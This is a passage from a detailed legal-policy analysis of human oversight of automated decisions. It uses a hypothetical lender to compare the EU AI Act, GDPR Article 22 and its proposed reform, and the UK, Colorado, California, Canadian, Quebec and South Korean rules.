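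- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The lender's supplier would have to show reviewers what a score means and which groups of applicants the model handles badly, either on the screen or in instructions they can use. An "override" button alone would not be enough, because reviewers who see only a score of 430 cannot interpret it. The Act is weaker than it looks on automation bias, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. A warning on the screen might satisfy that wording, even though being aware of the tendency does not mean that reviewers will resist it.

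For credit scoring, as for most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own product against the Act, so nobody independent has to check any of this before the lender buys the system. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

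Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks and similar institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

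The deployer must also tell people when it uses a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This part of Article 26 is valuable to applicants because they can hardly question a score they don't know about.

A deployer becomes a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. A lender that retrains a purchased model on its own customers' records should check whether this counts as a substantial modification, because if it does, the lender also takes on the provider's duties under Article 14.

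### Who must assess the effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from the list. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every listed use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers the lender, but generally not a private employer that screens job applicants with AI. That exclusion is hard to justify given how much can depend on getting a job.

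The assessment has to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, and the specific harms they might suffer. It also has to describe the arrangements for human oversight and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. If the lender describes the harms honestly, it will have to address the fact that its model refuses half of the applicants in group B and a quarter of those in group A.

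The deployer must send the result to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if the facts change. If its GDPR assessment already covers some of the same points, the new one can build on it. But the authority does not have to approve the document, and a deployer that finds a serious risk to a group of applicants does not breach Article 27 by going ahead. The assessment leaves a written record of what the organisation knew beforehand. That record could be awkward for the organisation in a later dispute, which may be the main reason to expect the duty to change anything.

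### When the high-risk duties begin

These duties were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission published two proposals to simplify EU digital law: the Digital Omnibus, which covers data protection among other subjects, and the Digital Omnibus on AI (law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR, cookie rules, Data Act*, 2025). Parliament approved the AI proposal in June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, gave its final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The postponed deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

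| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply to its category comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The lender could therefore put its model into service in November 2027 and avoid Articles 14, 26 and 27 as long as it made no significant design change. This would be a poor plan, because a credit model that nobody updates becomes less accurate as the economy changes, and Article 22 would still apply.

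### The lender under both laws

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system, so a company can comply with either article and violate the other.

| How the lender handles refusals | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends the letters; a trained supervisor watches them and can stop or reverse any of them | Solely automated, so the lender needs an exception and must offer the safeguards | Can comply |
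| A reviewer signs each refusal without opening the file | Probably still solely automated | Fails if the reviewer lacks the training, authority or support to do more |
| A trained reviewer studies each refusal for 12 minutes and can change it | Probably outside the article | Likely to comply, if she also understands where the model fails |

The supervisor in the first row is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, and Article 14 allows that kind of oversight. Under Article 22, her role does not count as human involvement in the cases where she did not step in, because no person influenced those refusals.

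A harder case in the second row is a reviewer who has excellent training, full authority and plenty of time, but still signs without reading. The provider has met Article 14, since she could oversee the system effectively. The lender has assigned a competent person, as Article 26 requires, but it might be in breach if the provider's instructions require reviewers to open the file, or if the lender's own monitoring should have revealed the problem. A refused applicant would have a more direct route under Article 22, where the only issue is what the reviewer actually did.

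The laws also give the applicant different remedies. A breach of Article 22 makes the refusal itself unlawful, and the applicant can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The AI Act lets people complain to a market supervisor and, in some cases, obtain an explanation, but it doesn't give them a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 22, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26.

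Neither law specifies how many mistakes an overseer must catch. A lender could document its overseers' real influence for Article 22 with a modest number of overturned refusals, and their ability for Article 14 with training records and a well-designed screen, even if they missed most wrongful refusals. I wouldn't quite call this a loophole, because legislators could hardly set one detection rate for loans, benefits and border checks.

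### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The first of the Commission's two proposals, on data protection, is still under negotiation. It would change Article 22 in two ways. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission proposed saying instead that such a decision is allowed "only where" one of the same three grounds applies. It also proposed that the contract ground should apply whether or not a person could have made the decision instead.

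The Commission argues that the proposal would provide legal certainty by clarifying for lenders what counts as necessary. People would keep the three safeguards.

Opponents say the proposal would change the basic rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the new necessity test would give controllers much more discretion. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise says the proposal departs from the general ban and would make automated decisions easier.

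I think the change from "right" to "only where" is the less important of the two, because the list of grounds remains closed and the Court of Justice already interprets the present right as a prohibition. But judges tend to interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they might interpret conditions attached to a permission less strictly.

The new necessity test would let the lender send out all 3,000 refusals without a human check, even though it has the staff to check them. Applicants would then have to rely on asking for human intervention afterwards. If 60 of the refusals were wrong and one in ten refused applicants asked for a review, a reviewer would see six of the mistakes, assuming the wrongly refused were as likely to ask as the rest.

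The member states were wary at first. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was their first draft of a common position on this part of the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 and a new definition of personal data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also said that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was gone. Supporters of reform were less pleased with the Council's direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that much of the planned GDPR reform had ended up in recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, and in regulators' guidance.

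The Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopts only part of the Commission's idea. It restores the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but appears to keep the looser necessity test. Under its recital on Article 22, the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from using solely automated processing. Where several equally effective automated solutions exist, the controller should choose the less intrusive one, but this comparison does not include the option of a human decision.

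EDRi's relief in March was therefore premature, at least on necessity, though the June draft keeps the three safeguards and the limits on special categories of data.

The governments did not agree on that draft. A group led by Germany asked for more time and the item came off the agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech industry association AAVIT. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors considered a new compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October. The Council circulated the text the next day as document 14756/26.

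It is unclear whether the June wording on Article 22 survived into this mandate. Automated decisions were not the governments' main dispute in the autumn. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, summarises what was agreed on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and does not mention Article 22. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but the German objections described there concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Readers who need the Council's exact position can check Article 22 and recital 38 in document 14756/26, particularly whether the contract exception still contains the phrase about decisions that could be taken "otherwise than by solely automated means".

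Parliament has not adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. Cornelißen gives February 2027 as the expected date. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The best indication so far of Parliament's position is a joint draft report that the civil liberties and industry committees published in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties committee draft. Committee drafts can change a good deal before the full Parliament votes.

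The lender should base its plans on the current Article 22, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA. If it automated its refusals now in the hope of a looser necessity test, it would be breaking current law, and Parliament may reject the change.

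## Finding out what United Kingdom, Colorado and California law requires

The United Kingdom has already loosened its rule on automated decisions further than the European Commission proposes to loosen the EU's. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation in the UK may let software alone refuse someone a loan or a job, provided it offers the person four safeguards. Duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027 in Colorado, under a new statute, and in California, under rules made by the state's privacy agency. The UK and California duties apply only if people had too little part in the decision, while Colorado's apply whenever the software's output made a real difference to the result, even if a person made the decision.

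### The UK's four safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22, which banned solely automated decisions with three exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not cover decisions taken before 5 February.

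Under Article 22C, a controller that takes a significant decision by software alone must have measures in place that:

1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let them make representations about it;
3. let them obtain human intervention;
4. let them contest it.

The last three come from the old Article 22. The first is new as a safeguard, and the ICO interprets it strictly in its draft guidance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", so a controller cannot just repeat its privacy notice. The safeguards apply to favourable decisions as well as refusals.

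The controller still needs one of the general legal grounds for using personal data. It can now rely on its own legitimate interests, which were not among the three exceptions in the old article. It cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a newer ground that covers listed purposes such as preventing crime and does not require the controller to weigh its interests against the person's.

The old approach still applies to special categories of data. Article 22B prohibits a solely automated significant decision based "entirely or partly" on such data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

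The word "partly" means that a whole refusal comes under the stricter rule if, for example, the model uses a note in the applicant's file that explains a missed payment by a stay in hospital. Consent to the use of the note alone would not be enough because, as the rule is worded, consent has to cover income, debts and everything else the model used. The contract condition would rarely help either, because few loans serve a substantial public interest. The hypothetical lender should therefore find out whether any of its model's inputs, including free-text fields, contain data covered by the stricter rule.

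If none do, the lender can send all 3,000 monthly refusals and 7,000 approvals without a human check. It no longer has to argue that automation is necessary.

### How much human involvement is enough in the UK

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act does not specify how much weight to give this factor. The natural reading is that a reviewer who has little besides a score to go on will struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful.

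Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. For instance, a regulation could treat involvement as meaningful if a reviewer has read the file for a set time. The Secretary of State can also add to the safeguards, but cannot use this power to amend Article 22C itself.

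The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026), uses "automated decision-making" only for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. An organisation therefore has to judge whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful before it knows whether the rest of the guidance applies to it. The ICO has had a settled view of what makes involvement meaningful for some years. Its 2020 guidance on AI called for reviewers who take an active rather than token part, weigh the system's recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

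The ICO's consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in June. A final version may have been published since, so readers should check the ICO's website before relying on the text. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance will inform that code.

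The rule for police forces is slightly different and covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if someone with meaningful involvement reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is far weaker. The restrictions don't apply if the process gave a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody took it. A supervisor who could have halted a decision but wasn't paying attention would satisfy that test, but would not count as meaningfully involved under Article 22A.

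### What the ICO found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their use of automated tools in recruitment. It published its findings on the same day as the draft guidance. Its main finding, as quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, was that many employers using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise this or know which safeguards they owed candidates. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO also found serious weaknesses in safeguards, risk assessments and openness with candidates.

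This evidence is limited because the ICO talked to employers rather than timing reviewers or re-examining rejected applications, and it worded its finding with "many" and "likely" instead of giving a count. Employers that cooperate with their regulator may also be more careful than most, in which case the problem is worse at other employers.

The finding gives reason to doubt the low estimate of automated decision-making in another ICO document from the same month. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But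 the recruitment study suggests that employers apply such labels to decisions in which nobody was meaningfully involved. If employers misjudge human involvement this readily, surveys that rely on their answers will undercount automated decision-making.

The survey figures on human checks have the same weakness. In one government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. In finance, a 2024 Bank of England survey found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In the other 53%, human involvement could range from an underwriter's careful review to a click on "confirm".

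### Why Colorado repealed its 2024 act

Colorado's first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but stated reservations, including that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

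In April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the act. Together, the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) and the National Law Review show that Polis signed its replacement on 14 May, when the old duties were due to begin in June. The replacement gives no reason for the repeal, but the cuts suggest a likely one. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among the old act's most controversial parts.

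Discrimination by software remains illegal in Colorado under the state's ordinary anti-discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those laws, in proportion to their fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The act does not require either of them to check for bias beforehand, whereas the 2024 act would have required a deployer such as a lender to assess that risk before refusing anyone.

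### When Colorado's new act applies

The act covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits. Its exemptions include fraud prevention, many health-care organisations, and insurers that a separate Colorado law on algorithms already regulates.

Within those areas, the duties apply if a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical and incidental uses don't count. The 2024 act was broader, the law firm ZwillGen explains, because it applied even if an output only could have altered the decision.

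Human review doesn't exempt a decision from the act. The lender's score influences which applicants it refuses, so the act applies whether reviewers spend 12 minutes on a refusal or none. ZwillGen suggests that a deployer might fall outside the act if a person reviews every output alongside the underlying information and reaches an independent judgement. To use that argument, the lender would have to show that the score did not affect the result, which is hard when its reviewers see only files the model has already refused.

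The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, published draft rules on 11 August 2026 with two alternative tests for whether an automated output materially influenced a decision. It promised a revised draft by 23 September and issued one on 6 October. The revised draft adopts the second test and adds a presumption, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a response from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Under that presumption, an output materially influenced a decision if it was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome".

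A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off or that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or with other evidence from the time of the decision. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool. That is true, and such agreement will be common if the tool is good, but only the deployer has records of what its reviewer read. If an applicant or the attorney general had to prove influence first, a deployer would do best to keep no records.

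### What a Colorado deployer must do

Before using the system, the deployer must clearly tell people that it uses or will use the system in decisions about them. A prominent public notice near the point of contact, such as a link on the loan application page, is enough.

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played in it;
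- a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them.

An adverse outcome can also be a loan approved on materially worse terms than similar customers get, if those terms are likely to limit or effectively deny access to credit. The lender therefore needs to check its approvals at high interest rates as well as its refusals.

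The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), specifies what counts as a usable explanation. Saying that the refusal followed the company's internal standards is too vague, but saying that it was based on credit score and length of employment is specific enough. If a score was among the main reasons, the deployer must disclose it. A deployer that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision has broken the law, so using an unexplainable model is itself a legal risk.

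US federal law already requires lenders to send a notice with reasons when they refuse credit. Under the draft, that notice would be enough if the lender sends it within 30 days and it also covers the second and third items on the list. The lender would mostly have to add a few lines and a link to its existing letter.

A person who has had an adverse outcome can ask how to see and correct wrong facts in the data. This right doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct the income figure in her file but not the score of 430 that the model produced from it. She would need someone to decide again using the right figure, and for that she can request "meaningful human review". The act defines this as review by a person whom the deployer designates, who has "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision, and who:

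- "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- "is trained to conduct the review";
- "does not default to the system output";
- "has access to sufficient information to understand" what the output is for, its main limitations, what kinds of data went in, and which factors chiefly produced it.

This is more exacting than the UK wording. "Primary evidence" means that the lender's reviewer should look at payslips and bank statements, not a summary with a score. The third item concerns what the reviewer does, so a well-trained person who signs without thinking fails it. It is also the hardest to prove, because agreeing with an accurate system looks the same as defaulting to it unless the reviewer records her reasons. The definition sets no minimum time for a review. It applies only to reviews that people request, so the staff who check refusals before the letters go out don't have to meet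 it.

The deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act required human review where technically feasible, so the new wording lets a deployer argue that review would cost too much. The attorney general's rules will determine how far that argument can go, and are to list the relevant factors. The August draft required an independent reviewer and ruled out automated help, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Crenshaw complains that the October version still goes beyond the statute.

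Developers must also give deployers a statement of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Both must keep records for three years.

### Who will enforce it, and from when

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a refused applicant cannot sue under the act. If a violation looks fixable, the attorney general must first give notice and allow 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This grace period ends in 2030. Legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, a deployer that ignored the act could probably go unnoticed for some time.

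The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. It is unclear whether the department has since adopted a final text. Crenshaw quotes a letter accompanying the October draft, in which the department said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw notes that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later.

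The lawsuit adds some doubt about the date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's case might delay the new act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was suspended because of the case. But xAI filed it against the 2024 act, and the department has kept writing rules with a January start. A deployer would be unwise to count on a delay unless a court orders one that clearly covers the new act.

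### What California's rules cover

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a general privacy law from 2018. State lawyers approved them in September 2025, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. Certain businesses have had to carry out risk assessments since January 2026, and the first submissions to the agency are due on 1 April 2028, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

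The rules apply to technology that uses personal information to make decisions in place of people, or to "substantially replace human decisionmaking", as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the text. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
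2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three are necessary. A reviewer at the lender who signs refusals without opening the file fails the second, even if she is well trained. A reviewer who studies every file but needs a manager's permission to approve a loan fails the third.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. It would have covered the lender's score even with a diligent reviewer, and would have made California's rules close to Colorado's current ones. The agency dropped that wording. It also removed every mention of artificial intelligence from the rules, and one commenter worried that companies would then claim exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that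 meets the definition, including AI.

California's rules exclude many organisations and much data. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits. California's list of significant decisions is shorter than Colorado's and has no separate heading for insurance or public benefits.

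For the lender, the biggest gap in California's rules is financial data. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which applies to what lenders collect for personal and household loans. Most of the lender's 10,000 applications would therefore fall outside the automated decision rules even if no human looked at them. The rules could still cover business loans to sole traders and the lender's own hiring. Colorado's act covers various kinds of data that California exempts, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes, and has provisions written specifically for creditors.

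### Opting out or appealing in California

A covered business must give notice before or when it collects the information it plans to use. The notice has to explain how the system works, what kinds of information affect its output, and what part a human plays. It must also tell people about their rights, including the right to opt out, and explain what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system used their information, what output it produced about them and how the business used that output.

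The business can then either let people opt out, in which case it needs another way to decide their cases, or decide by software and let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Neither the UK nor Colorado gives people a right to opt out in advance.

Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs, since only people who are unhappy with the result will appeal. An opt-out has to be available to anyone who dislikes the idea of an automated decision, including people the software would have approved. The opt-out is more useful to an applicant with unusual circumstances, because a person would look at her case before any refusal.

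Under one exception, a business does not have to offer either route if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to perform when making an admission or hiring decision, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence on both points, so it has a reason to test for bias, which Colorado's new act does not give it.

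### What a token reviewer saves the lender

If one in ten of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants asks for a second look, and each takes a reviewer half an hour, that comes to 300 requests and 150 hours a month. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to sign a refusal without reading it. The table compares the hours the lender would spend if it acted on its own view of which duties apply. The first column of hours assumes California's rules cover the loans and the lender chooses appeals over an opt-out.

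| What happens before a refusal goes out | UK and California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer studies each file for 12 minutes | 600 hours | 750 hours |
| A reviewer signs each refusal unread, and the lender counts this as human involvement | 25 hours | 175 hours |
| Nothing; software sends the letter | 150 hours | 150 hours |

In the UK and California, having a token reviewer sign off on the software's decisions is by far the cheapest option, because the lender stops offering second reviews. This is unlawful, since a signature alone doesn't count as human involvement for the ICO or under California's definition. But the lender classifies its own decisions, and its mistakes are hard to detect. A lender that believes its reviewers are involved doesn't tell applicants that software decided, so they have no reason to complain. The ICO's recruitment study suggests that this misclassification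 happens without bad faith.

Under Colorado's trigger, a lender that signs refusals without reading them spends 25 hours and gains nothing, because it still owes applicants the notice, the explanation and a second review. Applicants also learn that a system was involved, so they can ask what the human did.

The wider trigger creates more paperwork, because the lender must explain about 3,000 refusals a month even if its reviewers are excellent. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) argues that Colorado's threshold is far below California's and could disrupt routine business. The burden on lenders is modest because federal law already requires them to give reasons for refusals. It will be much heavier for an employer that ranks thousands of applicants and has never explained a rejection.

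The other drawback is that a Colorado lender that pays for 600 hours of real checking still has all the duties that follow, so it might save money by dismissing its reviewers and waiting for complaints. Only one refused applicant in ten asks for a second look, so most wrongful refusals would then stand. In the UK and California, real checking spares the lender those duties for its refusals, but at these figures full automation with safeguards is still cheaper.

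Colorado's October draft is meant to restore some of that reward, because a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that its decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. This also restores some of the temptation to exaggerate the human's role. The deployer at least needs evidence from the time of the decision, and a signature on an unopened file would be poor evidence of an independent review. But a deployer that wrongly decides it has rebutted the presumption will also stop sending notices, and only staff in an office that has budgeted for less than half an additional position can discover the error.

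## How Canada, South Korea, China, Australia and Brazil write the duty

Canada's federal government scores how much harm a system could do before it goes live, and uses the score to decide whether a person must make the decisions. Quebec, South Korea, China and Brazil give people rights after software has decided alone, though South Korea also requires human supervision of some AI systems. Australia requires only a disclosure in the organisation's privacy policy, starting on 10 December 2026.

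### Canada's federal directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments but not companies. It has covered new systems since April 2020, and the government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system if it makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. As in Colorado, adding a token reviewer therefore does not exempt a system.

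The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire that departments must complete at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They must then publish the result. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, on matters such as the data, the algorithm, and how long a decision's effects last. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level, which determines the human's role.

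| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person must make the final decision |

If a federal agency used the hypothetical lender's model for its own loans and scored it at Level III, a person would have to decide all 10,000 applications, including the approvals. At 12 minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours a month, compared with the 600 the lender needs to check refusals, so the agency would have a strong incentive to give the model a lower score.

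It could do so legitimately. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks, such as through consultations, audit trails and checks on data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. If the agency started with 95 risk points (56%, Level III), the deduction would leave it with about 81 (48%, Level II), and the software could then decide alone. Projects that score between 51% and 58% before the deduction deserve close attention in a compliance review, because in that range the answers about safeguards determine whether a person has to decide.

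Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Not knowing the answer to a question about risk therefore lowers the score, so a department that has never studied how its system affects disabled applicants could end up at a lower level than one that has studied it and found a problem.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one machine-learning system, completed under an older version of the directive, report a score of 30 points, which placed the system at Level I, the lowest level. The department only had to publish a general explanation of common results. It did not need to arrange peer review, notify the people affected or involve humans directly in decisions.

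The 2023 text of the directive required specific points for human intervention at Levels III and IV but did not define what the person had to do. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that people at those levels review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find and correct problems. The draft would also add a notice requirement at Level I.

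These proposals would bring the directive close to what privacy regulators asked for at the Global Privacy Assembly. The government's summary of the June 2025 amendments covers better testing, monitoring and senior accountability, but not the detailed wording on human involvement. Departments should take that wording from the current Appendix C, because parts of the draft changed before adoption.

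Enforcement is internal. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act. The directive does not create a new appeal, but the department must point the people affected to any existing means of challenge. Publishing the assessments partly substitutes for an outside enforcer, since journalists and advocates can read them and dispute the answers.

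### Quebec's right to put one's case

Companies in Quebec fall under a provincial privacy act. Its rule on automated decisions, section 12.1, came into force in September 2023, two years after the amending law received assent, according to the law firm Lavery's annotated *Amended Private Sector Act*. The rule applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of it (Québec Official Publisher, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*, 1993).

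The section has no threshold of significance. An online shop whose software denies a known customer a discount has the same duties as a lender that refuses a mortgage. The business must tell the person that software made the decision, at the latest when it communicates the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose:

- the personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, with the principal factors and parameters;
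- the person's right to have that information corrected.

The business must also give the person an opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". The lender could not, for example, send the observations to a call centre whose staff have no access to the file. But the section does not expressly require the staff member to reopen the case, reply or change anything. A business could satisfy the literal wording just by letting the person submit observations, although the right to send them to someone who can review the decision makes little sense unless that person considers them.

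Section 12.1 doesn't let people refuse an automated decision, and the business needs no special justification for making one. The section doesn't define "exclusively" either, so the lender could try to avoid the section by having someone sign the loan refusals, as it could in the UK.

The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, which may be anonymous. It can order a business to fix its practices. A business that fails to inform people or to let them submit observations risks an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The business can avoid the penalty if the Commission accepts its written undertaking to remedy the failure and the business complies with the terms.

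Another section requires businesses to keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so a reviewer can check it if a complaint arrives months later. The Commission had to report by 14 June 2026 on how the act is working, and a committee of the National Assembly must then consider whether to amend it, so section 12.1 could change.

### South Korea's right to refuse

South Korea added Article 37-2 to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023. The employment law alliance Ius Laboris reports that it has applied since 15 March 2024. The article covers decisions by "a completely automated system", which Ius Laboris explains as one that operates without substantive human intervention. On that definition, the article would still cover a decision that someone signed without reading the file.

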